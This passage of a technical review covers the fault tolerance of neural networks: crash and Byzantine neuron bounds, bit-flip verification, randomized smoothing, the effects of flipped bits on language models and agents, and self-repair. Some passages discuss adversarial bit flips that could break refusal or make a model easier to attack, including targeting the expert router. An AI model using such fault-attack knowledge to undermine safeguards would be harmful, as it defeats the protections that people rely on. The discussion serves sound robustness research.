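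The most direct follow-up to the theorem is *Fault-tolerant foundation models* (McCourt, Fiete and Chuang, 2026), which shares two authors with it. The researchers note that the original construction is not necessarily efficient, and ask whether language models can learn to tolerate faults more efficiently. They trained thousands of models with up to 930 million weights. In each matrix multiplication, they set random blocks of four numbers to zero with a probability $p$ of up to 20%, during both training and use. This imitates a proposed low-voltage chip that checks its arithmetic using remainders and discards any group of four products that fails the check. The chip turns errors of any size into crash faults, and the model has to tolerate the missing values.

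For each model, McCourt and colleagues worked out the size of a fault-free model that predicts text equally well. If a faulty model with 100 million weights matches a fault-free one with 60 million, its useful share is 60%. If the models relied on simple repetition, this share should keep falling toward zero as they grow. The measured share fell at first but rose again beyond a certain size. They take this as a sign that the models learn efficient codes, and conjecture that below some threshold for $p$ the useful share never drops below a fixed positive value.

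The researchers' fitted curves are compatible with both a share that levels off and one that eventually collapses. They estimate that an experiment with 100 billion weights would take about $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations. They also kept some parts of the models free of faults, including the activation functions and the first and last layers. Even a proof of the conjecture would not guarantee refusal, because the conjecture concerns random faults and the average prediction error on web text. A model's average error could stay nearly unchanged even if the model lost a behavior that ordinary text rarely requires.

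## Proving fault tolerance for a network that is already trained

El Mhamdi and Guerraoui ask how many neurons a trained network can lose, without retraining, before its output is off by more than a given amount. Testing can't answer this even for small networks. *On The Robustness of a Neural Network* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2017) gives the example of a satellite chip with 150 neurons that may lose 50 of them to radiation within ten years. An engineer would have to test about $2\times10^{40}$ combinations of 50 lost neurons, each on every possible input. A bound calculated from the weights covers all these cases at once.

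### One hidden layer

Take a network with a single layer of neurons between its input and its output. The output is a weighted sum of the activations,

$$\hat F(x)=\sum_i w_i\,y_i(x),$$

and every activation $y_i$ lies between 0 and 1, as it does for neurons that apply the S-shaped sigmoid function. The network should stay within a distance $\varepsilon$ of some target function. (Here $\varepsilon$ is an error in the output, not the fault probability of a gate.) Suppose it does better than necessary and stays within a smaller distance $\varepsilon'$. The difference $\varepsilon-\varepsilon'$ is slack that faults can use up.

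If neuron $i$ crashes, the term $w_i y_i$ disappears from the sum. This changes the output by at most $|w_i|$, and therefore by at most $w_{\max}$, the size of the largest outgoing weight. If $f$ neurons crash, the output changes by at most $f\,w_{\max}$, so the total error stays within $\varepsilon$ as long as

$$f \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon-\varepsilon'}{w_{\max}}.$$

With a slack of 0.05 and a largest weight of 0.001, the network tolerates 50 crashes, wherever an adversary places them.

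No better bound can be proved from these numbers alone, because 51 crashed neurons might all have a weight of 0.001 and an activation near 1, on an input where the undamaged network is already off by $\varepsilon'$ in the same direction. Someone who knows all the weights can often prove a better bound by adding up the $f$ largest. For example, if one weight is 0.001 and the rest are 0.0001, the same slack covers 491 crashes.

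The slack comes from having more neurons than the task requires. A network with the smallest number of neurons that can achieve $\varepsilon$ tolerates no crashes, because losing one neuron would leave too few.

One can also raise tolerance without retraining by replacing each neuron with $r$ copies that have the same incoming weights and dividing the outgoing weights by $r$. The copies together contribute $r\cdot\frac{w}{r}\cdot y = wy$, so the network computes the same function. But $w_{\max}$ is $r$ times smaller, so the network tolerates $r$ times as many crashes. With ten copies of each neuron, the network in the example tolerates 500 crashes. This helps against an adversary who can corrupt a fixed number of neurons, but it does not improve the worst-case bound when a fixed share of the neurons fails, because ten times as many neurons then means ten times as many failures.

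Copying doesn't help against a Byzantine neuron with unlimited output. Suppose such a neuron has weight $w\neq0$, the other terms add up to $S$, and the target value is $F$. The neuron can send a value $y$ with $|wy| > |F-S|+\varepsilon$, and then

$$|F-S-wy| \;\ge\; |wy|-|F-S| \;>\; \varepsilon.$$

The bound applies again if the values a faulty neuron can send are capped. If it can send anything from −1 to 1 when the correct value is between 0 and 1, its error is at most 2, so the network in the example tolerates 25 such faults instead of 50.

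### Errors that grow from layer to layer

In a deeper network, one faulty neuron disturbs every neuron in the next layer, and all of them pass the disturbance on. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui bound the resulting change in the output by

$$\text{Fep} = C\sum_{l=1}^{L} f_l\,K^{L-l}\,w^{(L+1)}\prod_{l'=l+1}^{L}(N_{l'}-f_{l'})\,w^{(l')},$$

which they call the forward error propagation. The network tolerates the faults if this is smaller than $\varepsilon-\varepsilon'$. The symbols mean the following:

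- $L$ is the number of layers. Layer $l$ has $N_l$ neurons, of which $f_l$ are faulty.
- $C$ is the largest error in a faulty neuron's output, which is 1 for a crashed sigmoid neuron. (For Byzantine neurons, the paper uses the cap on the transmitted value, which is slightly too small if that value can have the wrong sign.)
- $K$ is the steepest slope of the activation function. If the sum entering a healthy neuron is off by $e$, its output is off by at most $Ke$.
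- $w^{(l)}$ is the size of the largest weight on any connection into layer $l$, and $w^{(L+1)}$ is the same for connections into the output.

Suppose a network has three layers of 100 neurons, the largest weight is 0.05 everywhere, and $K$ and $C$ are both 1. If a neuron in the first layer crashes, each neuron in the second layer is off by at most 0.05. Each neuron in the third layer adds up 100 of these errors, each multiplied by at most 0.05, so it is off by at most 0.25. The output adds up the 100 errors from the third layer in the same way and is off by at most 1.25.

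Every additional layer multiplies the bound by five, so the bound for a crash in the first of ten layers is about 98,000. The output is a sum of 100 terms, each at most 0.05 in size, so a crash in an earlier layer can change it by at most 5, and the bound is too loose to be useful.

El Mhamdi and Guerraoui nevertheless call the bound tight, because at every step of the proof there is a case where the error is as large as the bound allows. This happens when all the weights are at their maximum size with the same sign, and all the neurons operate where their activation function is steepest. These conditions can hold together when the error is small. If the faulty neuron is off by only one millionth, the output of the ten-layer network could be off by almost 0.1. A larger error pushes the sigmoid neurons away from their steepest point, so the actual output error is smaller than the bound.

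The growth depends on the product of $K$, the number of neurons and the largest weight. This product is 5 in the example. If the largest weight were 0.005, it would be 0.5, and a crash in the first of ten layers could change the output by at most 0.00001. But then all 100 neurons in the first layer together could change the output by at most 0.001, so the network would give almost the same output for every input. A bound of this kind can't easily be small for errors, which a network should suppress, and large for signals, which it has to pass on.

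The same reasoning covers faulty connections and low-precision arithmetic. If a faulty connection delivers a value that is off by $e$, the receiving neuron is off by at most $Ke$, so the fault acts like a neuron fault one layer later. A similar formula bounds the effect of low-precision arithmetic, where every neuron is slightly off. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui also suggest saving time by letting the next layer start without the slowest few neurons in a layer, if the network can tolerate their absence.

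To try to make the formula more realistic, El Mhamdi and colleagues replace the largest weight with the average weight. If the average is 0.01, the ten-layer network's bound of 98,000 becomes an estimate of 0.01. They checked such estimates on small random networks, where they could test every combination of crashes, and on larger networks that recognize handwritten digits. But the estimates are for the average damage over all sets of crashed neurons, so they no longer cover an adversary who picks the worst set.

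### Random crashes

If crashes are random, the average and spread of the damage may be enough for a guarantee. *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in The Continuous Limit* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2019) assumes that each neuron crashes independently with a small probability $p$. It defines a network as $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-fault-tolerant if the probability that crashes increase its loss (the error that training minimizes) by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most $\delta$.

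This probability is taken over inputs as well as crashes, so the guarantee is weaker than one that holds for each input. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a model with $\delta=0.001$ could fail on every harmful request and still satisfy the definition.

Computing the average damage exactly is NP-hard, so the researchers approximate it. Let $g_i$ be the sensitivity of the output to neuron $i$, meaning the change in the output per unit of change in the activation $y_i$. A crash removes $y_i$ and changes the output by about $-g_iy_i$. If the effects of several crashes simply add up, the total change $\Delta$ has

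$$\text{mean} \approx -p\sum_i g_i y_i, \qquad \text{variance} \approx p\sum_i (g_i y_i)^2.$$

Calculating both takes about as long as running the network once.

Two networks with 1,000 neurons show how much the variance matters. Suppose all activations are 1 and $p=0.001$. One network outputs the average of all its neurons, and the other outputs the value of a single neuron. Failures lower both outputs by 0.001 on average. In the first network, the drop usually stays close to that average, with a standard deviation of 0.001. The second network is right 99.9% of the time and otherwise outputs 0, so its standard deviation is 0.032.

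The approximation requires networks that resemble the first one. El-Mhamdi and colleagues assume that neighboring neurons compute similar things, so widening a layer is like measuring a smooth curve at more points. In the limit, the layer becomes a continuous function, hence the "continuous limit" in the paper's title. Copying every neuron many times satisfies this assumption, and convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights across an image, can satisfy it too. Ordinary training doesn't ensure it, and the approximation can fail for ReLU neurons because their activation function has a kink at zero. The crash rate $p$ also limits the layer sizes the guarantee covers. For $p=0.001$, each layer needs between 1,000 and a million neurons.

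Under these assumptions, doubling the width of a layer halves its contribution to the variance. For a fixed total number of neurons, it is best to avoid narrow layers, since a layer with too few neurons can become a single point of failure. Widening doesn't reduce the mean damage, but training may already have made it small. At a minimum of the training loss, small changes to the weights have almost no effect on the average loss, so the mean damage averaged over the training inputs is close to zero. This may help explain why trained networks often survive the loss of a few neurons, although it doesn't rule out serious damage on particular inputs.

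Chebyshev's inequality turns the two numbers into a guarantee:

$$\delta = \frac{\text{variance}}{(\varepsilon-\text{mean})^2}.$$

If the mean damage is 0.001, the standard deviation is 0.003 and the acceptable damage is 0.01, then $\delta$ is about 11%. Running several copies of the network and taking the median of their outputs quickly reduces the failure probability, because the median can only be wrong if at least half the copies are. The probability falls to about 1.2% with five copies and 0.007% with 15. As with majority votes, the copies must fail independently and the component that computes the median must work.

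The researchers also add a penalty to the training loss, known as a regularizer, that makes the network easier to certify. Its main term is

$$\lambda\sum_i\left(\frac{\partial\,\text{loss}}{\partial y_i}\,y_i\right)^2,$$

which is the variance formula applied to the loss, without the factor $p$. It discourages the network from depending heavily on any single neuron. Other terms penalize large weights, unequal weights and differences between neighboring neurons.

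One experiment used sigmoid networks of about 100 neurons, trained on handwritten digits with ten different rates of dropout, a method that switches off random neurons during training. More dropout should make a network more tolerant of crashes. The variance formula ranked 3.6% of the pairs of networks in the wrong order. An older bound, which multiplies the norms of the weight matrices, got 32% of the pairs wrong when used to predict the variance. The regularizer made networks about as resilient as dropout did. The formula also correctly predicted the size of the errors in VGG16, a much larger image classifier.

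The certified example was much smaller. For an acceptable damage of 0.009 and a failure probability of one in 100,000, the algorithm produced a digit classifier with 500 neurons in its first layer and ran 20 copies of it. The algorithm certifies one input at a time, though the researchers describe how to extend it to averages over inputs. It also relies on a guess at how sharply the underlying continuous function bends, and the certificate may not hold if that guess is wrong.

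### Small changes to many weights

Rounding changes nearly every weight by a small amount. In *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations*, Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021) let an adversary change every weight in a layer by up to $\varepsilon$, which now limits the change in the weights instead of the output. They ask whether these changes can eliminate the margin, the lead that a classifier's top class has over another class.

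If only the last layer changes, each weight into the top class can fall by $\varepsilon$ and each weight into its rival can rise by $\varepsilon$. The lead then shrinks by at most

$$2\varepsilon\sum_k z_k,$$

where the $z_k$ are the activations of the layer before. If these add up to 20 and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the lead shrinks by at most 0.4. Any image on which the top class leads by more than 0.4 keeps its label.

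Changes in an earlier layer $m$ can shrink the lead by at most

$$\varepsilon\;\Big(\sum_k \big|z^{(m-1)}_k\big|\Big)\;\Big(\prod_{k=m+1}^{L-1}R_k\Big)\;D,$$

where $R_k$ is the largest sum of absolute incoming weights for any neuron in layer $k$, and $D$ is the sum of absolute differences between the last-layer weights of the two classes. If several layers change, their contributions add up, and the activations have to be recalculated for the changed weights.

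The factor $R_k$ replaces El Mhamdi and Guerraoui's product of layer width and largest weight. In the example with 100 neurons per layer and a largest weight of 0.05, that product was 5. If most weights are around 0.01, $R_k$ may be close to 1, and the bound barely grows with depth. In practice the bound still tends to grow. Tsai and colleagues note that the error increases sharply from layer to layer, so the bound can cover only small changes.

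They also turn the bound into a training penalty, which they tested on a digit classifier with four layers of 128, 64, 32 and 10 neurons. The area under the curve of accuracy against attack strength was about twice that of normal training. When they rounded the weights to two bits, accuracy fell a third as much as it did for the standard network. These accuracies were measured against one type of attack and are not certified.

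Bit flips fit this framework poorly because a flip changes one weight by a large amount and leaves the others unchanged. A limit $\varepsilon$ large enough to cover a flipped top bit would also allow every other weight to change by that much.

### Checking every possible bit flip

Zhang and colleagues built a tool called BFAVerifier for this kind of fault. It takes a quantized network, whose weights are stored as short whole numbers, and a set of inputs, such as all slightly altered versions of one image. The attacker may flip up to a fixed number of bits in any one parameter. Unless it runs out of time, the tool either proves that no permitted flip changes the network's answer on any of these inputs or finds one that does.

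In one of the paper's examples, a small network with 4-bit weights gives its two classes scores of 0 and −0.14, so it picks the first class. One weight into the second class's output is −1, stored as 1111. Flipping one bit can turn it into −2, −3, −5 or 7. If it becomes 7, the second score rises to 1 and the network picks the second class instead.

The simplest approach would be to build a separate network for each possible flip and verify them one by one. BFAVerifier checks many flips of a weight together, in two stages:

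- The first stage replaces the weight with a range that contains all its possible values after the attack. It splits this range into a negative and a nonnegative part, since mixed signs make the calculation less precise. For the weight above, that gives −5 to −1 and the single value 7. It then calculates how high or low each neuron's activation can go for any weight in the range and any permitted input. If the right class always has the highest score, the weight is safe. If not, the tool halves the range and tries again.
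- The second stage takes the weights that remain and writes the question as a mixed-integer linear program, a system of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. A solution is a specific input and bit flip that change the answer. If there is no solution, the network is safe.

The first stage can flag harmless weights, because its ranges include combinations of values that can't occur together. But it never misses a dangerous weight, so an engineer would need to protect only the weights it flags. The second stage is exact but can be slow.

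Testing the first stage on 8-bit networks for handwritten digits took about 15 GPU-hours, compared with 488 for the one-by-one approach. For 4-bit networks, it took 14 hours instead of 73. These networks had up to 6.06 million parameters, but the researchers checked only a sample of at most 100 weights and 100 biases per layer. (A bias is the constant that a neuron adds to its sum.)

The networks were much smaller when the researchers checked all the parameters. Six of them had between 8,000 and 52,000 8-bit parameters, and the researchers tested each on 20 unaltered images. In 69 of these 120 tests, the tool found a single bit flip that changed the answer. In one network with about 52,000 parameters, 99.9% of the parameters passed the first stage on average, but all 20 images had at least one harmful flip. Random testing could easily miss such a flip. For two other networks, the tool proved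 that none of the 20 images had a harmful flip.

The largest networks that they checked completely had about 110,000 and 130,000 parameters. Each faced 360 tests, with 4-bit or 8-bit weights, up to four flipped bits and different amounts of change to the image:

| Parameters | Proved safe | Harmful flip found | No answer within an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110,000 | 316 | 10 | 34 |
| 130,000 | 296 | 10 | 54 |

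The first stage took about 12 minutes per test for an unchanged image and 34 minutes when the image could vary. Larger networks and those with 4-bit weights tended to be more robust.

The results were worse for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. The tests used retrained, 8-bit versions of its networks and covered 55 combinations of a network and a safety property that held without faults. Each combination was tested three times, allowing up to one, two or four flipped bits in one parameter. Of the 165 tests, 14 proved that the property still held, 133 found flips that broke it and 18 gave no answer. On average, the first stage cleared at least 98% of the parameters for each property, so an engineer could protect the rest with little overhead.

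BFAVerifier handles only one faulty parameter at a time. A network with 130,000 parameters has 8.4 billion pairs of them. At the first stage's speed of about six milliseconds per parameter, checking every pair would take a GPU about a year and a half per image. Zhang and colleagues leave multiple faulty parameters to future work. They also leave out networks that use floating-point numbers, which store an exponent separately. Flipping one exponent bit can turn 0.078125 into about $2.7\times10^{37}$, and the researchers argue that looking for attacks on such networks is more sensible than trying to prove there are none.

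Verifying a network with uncertain weights can be fundamentally harder than verifying one with uncertain inputs. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) explains why. A ReLU network with fixed weights can be described by linear equations and inequalities, but if the weights are unknown too, each neuron multiplies one unknown by another and the equations are no longer linear. The usual verification problems have fast algorithms when the weights are fixed and every neuron just outputs its weighted sum, with no activation function. But if the weights of such a network can vary within even very narrow ranges, verification is as hard as deciding whether a general system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, which experts believe is harder than the NP-complete problems.

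BFAVerifier avoids this difficulty because a flipped weight can only take a short list of values. Wurm's result also concerns the hardest cases, and particular networks may be much easier to verify. But the result suggests that verifiers built on linear arithmetic can't simply be extended to let all the weights vary at once. Wurm also cites a proof that adding random noise to a network's weights does not make exact verification easy in general.

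### Certificates from added noise

All the methods so far analyze the inside of the network, which becomes harder as it grows. Randomized smoothing only needs to run it. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) uses the method to protect image classifiers against altered inputs. It adds Gaussian noise to the image many times and outputs the most frequent answer. If this answer has a probability of at least $q>1/2$ under the noise, it stays the most frequent one for any change to the image of total size less than

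$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(q),$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For $q=0.99$, the limit is $2.33\,\sigma$. The proof works because slightly shifting a bell curve can only slightly change the probability of any event. It makes no assumption about the network's architecture and allows networks of any size. Since $q$ has to be estimated from samples, the certificate itself has a small chance of being wrong.

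*Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) formulates randomized smoothing for noise on any kind of object, not just images, and applies it to the labels of training data. In principle, one could apply it to a network's weights by keeping the input fixed, adding noise to the stored weights before each run, and taking a vote over the outputs.

The numbers are discouraging for bit flips, however. With noise of $\sigma=0.001$ on each weight and 99% agreement, the certificate covers changes of total size up to 0.0023. Suppose the weights are 8-bit numbers that represent values between −0.1 and 0.1. Flipping the top bit changes a weight by 0.1, which is 43 times the limit, and the certificate covers only a flip of either of the lowest two bits. Covering the top bit would require noise of about $\sigma=0.04$ on every weight, which would probably ruin the network.

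Random bit flips can also serve as the noise. Suppose each bit flips with a probability of 3 in 10,000. Noise alone then makes any given bit wrong in about 3 of 10,000 runs, but if an adversary has already flipped that bit, it is wrong in almost every run. In the worst case, all the failures seen under noise come from those few runs, and the attack makes such runs typical. To certify the vote against even one flipped bit, the failure rate under noise must therefore be below about 1.5 in 10,000. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) reports that random flips with the same 3-in-10,000 probability severely damaged OPT-125M, a small language model, in 26 of 500 trials, or 5.2%. That is about 350 times the limit, and some of the failures could be reproduced with a single flip.

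### From small classifiers to language models

A model with 27 billion parameters has over 200,000 times as many parameters to check as the largest networks that BFAVerifier checked completely. Each check would also take at least 200,000 times as long if the time grows in proportion to the size of the network. On the same GPU, the first stage would need about a million years for a single input. Faster hardware and better grouping of the flips would reduce this time, but the reduction would have to be enormous to make the check practical.

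Language models also contain operations that the classical formulas don't cover. An attention head compares a "query" from the current token with a "key" from each earlier one. It converts the resulting scores into shares that add up to 1, then uses them to average a third set of numbers, the "values". The network calculates these shares as it runs, so a fault can change both the shares and the values they multiply. The shares are also very sensitive to the scores. Raising one score by 10 multiplies its share relative to the others by about 22,000. But an average can't exceed the largest number in it. A fault in only a query or key can therefore direct attention to the wrong token, but it can't make the head's average arbitrarily large, whereas a faulty value can.

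*When Can Depth Replace Precision?* (2026) derives error bounds for imprecise arithmetic in attention heads and whole layers of transformers, the architecture behind most language models. The bounds add up the errors in the scores, the values and the later steps, so this type of analysis can cover attention. But they apply only when the activations stay within known limits, and a single large fault can push the activations outside those limits.

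Normalization layers rescale a list of numbers to a standard overall size, so one very large faulty value shrinks all the healthy ones. If a list contains 100 ones and a fault changes one of them to 1,000, normalization turns the faulty number into about 10 and each of the others into about 0.01. This limits the Byzantine value, so the simple proof that one such neuron defeats any network no longer works as written. But the healthy signals are now a hundred times weaker, and later layers may not be able to use them. Normalization also has no fixed slope to use as $K$, because it magnifies errors whenever the original numbers are small. McCourt and colleagues kept these layers free of faults in their experiments.

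A classifier gives one answer, but a language model generates hundreds of tokens, each dependent on the ones before it. If the model always picks the highest-scoring token, a proof can still proceed step by step. A verifier runs the undamaged model on a prompt and proves at every step that no permitted fault changes the top token. This guarantees that the damaged model generates exactly the same reply. However, a single near-tie anywhere in the reply makes the proof fail, even if both tokens would have led to a refusal.

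Most systems pick tokens at random according to the model's probabilities, which makes fault tolerance even harder to prove. If a fault can shift the probabilities at each step by up to 0.1 percentage points in total, the probability of a refusal could shift by up to 50 percentage points over 500 tokens.

A proof that replies stay the same also uses the undamaged model as the specification. For ACAS Xu, engineers can write the desired behavior as conditions on the aircraft's position, speed and advised turn, which a verifier can check directly. Refusal has no comparable definition. *Spec2Weights* (2026), which certifies small networks written by language models, notes that a certified network is only as correct as its specification. If the specification contains an outdated tax schedule, the method will certify a network that calculates the wrong tax.

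## How trained networks respond to random damage

Ordinary training does not reward a network for withstanding damage. Gradient descent reduces the error of an intact network, so it favors spare components only where they also improve the predictions. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) points out that capacity that helps only when a model is damaged looks like a waste of parameters, since that damage never occurs in normal use.

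Neural networks have an old reputation for degrading gracefully, meaning that a little damage does a little harm. *LLM-PRISM* describes a version of this belief for training, that gradient descent is noisy anyway, safeguards cap the size of each update, and billions of later updates dilute a wrong one. Hong and colleagues challenged the reputation in a 2019 paper on hardware fault attacks, with "graceless degradation" in its title. Experiments on language models give some support to both views. Most random faults do almost nothing and a few do great harm, so degradation looks graceful only when averaged over many faults.

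### One flipped bit in a language model

In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) tested three language models with 3.8 to 8.5 billion weights on 13 tasks. They flipped one random bit per run, either in a stored weight, which stayed wrong for the rest of the run, or in a newly computed activation, which corrupted a single calculation. The models always output the highest-scoring token, so any change in an answer came from the fault.

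Averaged over the three models, the largest drop in score on a multiple-choice task was 4.2 percentage points, from 83.7% to 79.5% on the yes-or-no questions of the BoolQ benchmark. The largest drop on a task with longer answers was 5 points, for writing code. Many combinations of task and fault lowered the score by less than one point. These are net drops, since a fault occasionally turns a wrong answer into a right one.

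Most of the damage seems to come from a single bit position. The models stored their numbers in the 16-bit format float16, which has one sign bit, five exponent bits and ten bits for the digits. Flipping the top exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies a number by $2^{16}$, so 0.02 becomes about 1,311. When Huang and colleagues flipped this bit in the activations of the model Phi, its accuracy on BoolQ fell from 84.0% to 62.8%. Flipping any other bit left accuracy above 80%. A random flip hits the top exponent bit one time in 16, so this bit alone should lower average accuracy by $21.2/16 \approx 1.3$ points. Random flips at the same stage did lower it by an average of 1.3 points, so the other 15 bits appear to contribute almost nothing to the drop.

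The effect of a flipped bit therefore depends heavily on the number format. Bfloat16, also common in language models, has eight exponent bits, and flipping the top one can multiply a number by $2^{128}$, or about $3\times10^{38}$. Huang and colleagues rank whole-number formats as the most robust, followed by float16, float32 and bfloat16.

Some operations are also more vulnerable than others. In each layer, the neurons first expand the numbers from the residual stream into a much longer list, then compress it back to the original length. Faults in the last layer's compressing step lowered BoolQ accuracy by 7 to 10 points, depending on the model, while faults in the expanding step did the least harm. Huang and colleagues explain that expansion spreads an error over many numbers while compression concentrates it. Another reason may be that the compressing step writes directly to the residual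 stream, so no later step in that layer can dampen the error. When Huang and colleagues used 8-bit whole numbers in the compressing steps alone, Phi's accuracy under faults rose from 79.4% to 81.7%, but its accuracy without faults fell by 1.1 points.

Later layers correct some errors, but not many. On a set of science questions, Phi scored 85.2% without faults, between 81.3% and 82.2% with a fault in one of its first 29 layers, and about 80.3% with a fault in one of its last three. An early fault lowered the score by around 3.5 points and a late one by around 4.9, so the layers after an early fault removed less than a third of the damage. Vulnerability can also change sharply from one layer to the next. Faults in the keys and values of earlier tokens, which the model keeps in memory, usually did little harm, but one in layer 9 lowered accuracy to 73.3%, compared with 82.5% for layer 8.

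The effect also depends on when the fault occurs. In a multiple-choice task, only the first generated token counts, so later faults make no difference. For longer answers, Huang and colleagues took one math problem and injected 100 faults at every fourth token between the 4th and the 64th. At most of these tokens, the answer almost always stayed right, but at two of them, up to 10% of the faults made it wrong. The researchers suspect that such tokens are important to the reasoning, as numbers in a calculation are. To protect only these tokens, an engineer would have to know their positions in advance, but the positions differ from prompt to prompt.

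Some faults are harmless only because the model isn't using the damaged part. Mixture-of-experts models divide many of their neurons into groups, called experts, and use only a few groups for each token. In the model Huang and colleagues tested, only 20% to 30% of the experts were active on the two tasks they examined. A flipped weight lowered its score on the science questions by 0.7 points, half the drop in the ordinary version. Idle experts don't take over from broken ones, so they don't provide redundancy, and the damage shows as soon as an input needs a broken expert. The router, which chooses the experts, is highly sensitive to errors. It holds less than 0.1% of the weights, so random faults rarely hit it, but an adversary could target it.

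Flipping two bits in the same weight lowered Phi's average over all 13 tasks more than twice as much as flipping one. The average was 65.5% without faults, 64.0% with one flipped bit and 61.9% with two.

Huang and colleagues did not test refusal or any other safety behavior. The closest task was TruthfulQA, whose multiple-choice questions invite common misconceptions. The largest average loss on it was 2.4 points. A model can do well on such questions and still comply with harmful requests.

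### Errors over a long task

An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, calling software tools and reading the results. It can notice a mistake and try again, but each mistake also becomes part of the text it works from. Rubey and colleagues compared their runs with flipped bits to about 2,400 undamaged runs on 218 tasks. The corrupted weight stayed in place for the whole run, so the damaged model had to find and fix its own errors.

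When a fault led to an invalid tool call, the two Qwen models still completed the task about a quarter of the time, and the Granite model did so 3% of the time. In those cases, the model either detected that the intended change had not happened, or compared the call with the tool's specification and rewrote it. Runs in which the model got stuck repeating one token never recovered, because the benchmark ends a run when the model stops taking valid actions.

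Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy on a smart-home benchmark fell from 75.6% to 71.4%, and its average output became 51% longer. Across all three benchmarks, its output grew by 38%. Here too, a few faults caused most of the average increase, since the runs with endless repetition produced 96% of the extra text.

A monitor could easily spot endless repetition. With other faults, the model stayed fluent and its actions were valid in form but wrong in content. In one example the agent misread a number, and in another it updated a transaction for no good reason. Rubey and colleagues note that checking whether the output is well formed would not catch these errors.

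This study measured safety behavior other than refusal on two benchmarks. On the one with planted instructions, random faults changed the average attack success rate by less than two percentage points in all three models. The other gives the model consequential decisions to make and counts harmful actions. With faults, the rate of harmful actions rose from 33.3% to 42.2% for Qwen3.6-27B, but fell from 5.6% to 3.4% for Qwen3.8-27B and from 5.6% to 4.5% for Granite. Agents behave differently from run to run even without faults, and Rubey and colleagues say that separating this variation from the effect of the faults would take more rigorous statistics. The results are therefore weak evidence for or against an effect of the average fault on safety. They don't weaken the earlier finding that one particular fault can make a model much easier to attack.

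### Self-repair

Researchers often study how language models work through ablation, removing or overwriting a component to see what depends on it. The output often changes less than they expect because later components make up for part of the loss, an effect called self-repair.

McGrath and colleagues studied how a language model with 7 billion weights responds to damage when completing factual statements, such as which sport an athlete plays. They overwrote the output of one layer at a time with outputs the same layer had produced for 15 other prompts. Because every layer adds a term to the residual stream, they could also calculate each layer's direct effect, which is how much its term raises the logit, or score, of the model's preferred next token.

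"The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations" reports that when an attention layer in the middle of the model was ablated, a later attention layer increased its own direct effect, which the paper calls the Hydra effect. Some late layers that normally push the preferred token's score down also pushed it down less. Together these responses restored about 70% of the lost score. At every layer past the 13th of 32, the repair was on average smaller than the loss. This measure is not very informative for the early layers, because they have almost no direct effect on the score and affect it by supplying input to later layers. Ablating the early layers did a lot of damage.

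Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single attention heads in several model families on ordinary text. They define self-repair as the actual change in the right token's score minus the change in the head's direct effect on that score. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the score, and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3.

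Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in many later layers, but it was incomplete and very uneven. The model might barely compensate for losing a head on one token, then overcompensate on the next and predict better than it did with the head. It did not seem to compensate at all for losing some basic heads, such as those that continue a repeated sequence. They doubted that one mechanism could explain all this, and described several candidates.

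The simplest is the final normalization layer, which divides the residual stream by its overall size $S$. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the new divisor $S'$ is smaller too and everything that remains gets larger. If the head's direct effect was $d$, the score changes by

$$\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\times\text{old score} \;-\; \frac{S}{S'}\,d.$$

With an old score of 15, a direct effect of 0.5 and a ratio of 1.02, the score changes by $0.30-0.51=-0.21$. The 2% rescaling makes up for more than half of the lost 0.5, although no component took over the head's function. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat the figure as a rough indication.

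The second mechanism is the release of suppression. Suppose that a head adds 1.0 to a score, and that later neurons respond to its signal by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head removes both terms, so the score falls by only 0.3. When one of the heads studied in Llama-7B was ablated, a single neuron made up for at least 10% of the head's effect in over 40% of the cases examined. The neurons involved vary from prompt to prompt.

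The third possibility is that many components can do the same job. An early head does the job, which removes the signal that it needs doing. If that head is missing, the signal remains and a later head responds to it. Rushing and Nanda call this the iterative inference hypothesis and consider it speculative.

### Suppression in undamaged models

Work published in 2026 mostly supports the second mechanism. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that earlier studies could not distinguish a backup that switches on from a component that always responds in proportion to its input, because those studies only compared a model with and without the ablated part. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons per model that carried much of the signal for the verdict. They then gradually varied the strength of this signal, $\lambda$.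 At $\lambda=1$ the signal has its normal strength, at 0 it carries no information about whether the statement is true or false, and at −1 it is the signal for the opposite verdict.

A backup that switches on would do nothing until the signal became weak enough. Instead, the contribution of most later components followed a straight line,

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda.$$

A component with an own contribution of 1 and a slope of $\gamma=-3$ opposes the verdict by 2 when the signal is intact, opposes it by 0.5 when the signal is at half strength, and supports it by 1 when the signal is gone. After an ablation, it looks like a backup that has just switched on, but the way it responds to the signal hasn't changed. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of these opposed the signal. Lines fitted to three signal strengths $\lambda$ also predicted the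 response at strengths in between, with a typical error of 9% of the response range. Ahmad and colleagues selected components whose weights connect them to words for truth and falsehood, so the numbers don't show how common such opposition is in the whole model.

Whole layers also partly correct each other, even in undamaged models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighboring layers add to the residual stream as models process text. In five of seven model families, a layer tends to write partly in the opposite direction to the layer before it, with a cosine similarity of about −0.2 on average. If both contributions are the same size, the second undoes a fifth of the first. The pattern is absent early in training and strengthens as training continues. It does not appear in GPT-2, where other researchers have found self-repair,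 so self-repair doesn't depend on this pattern.

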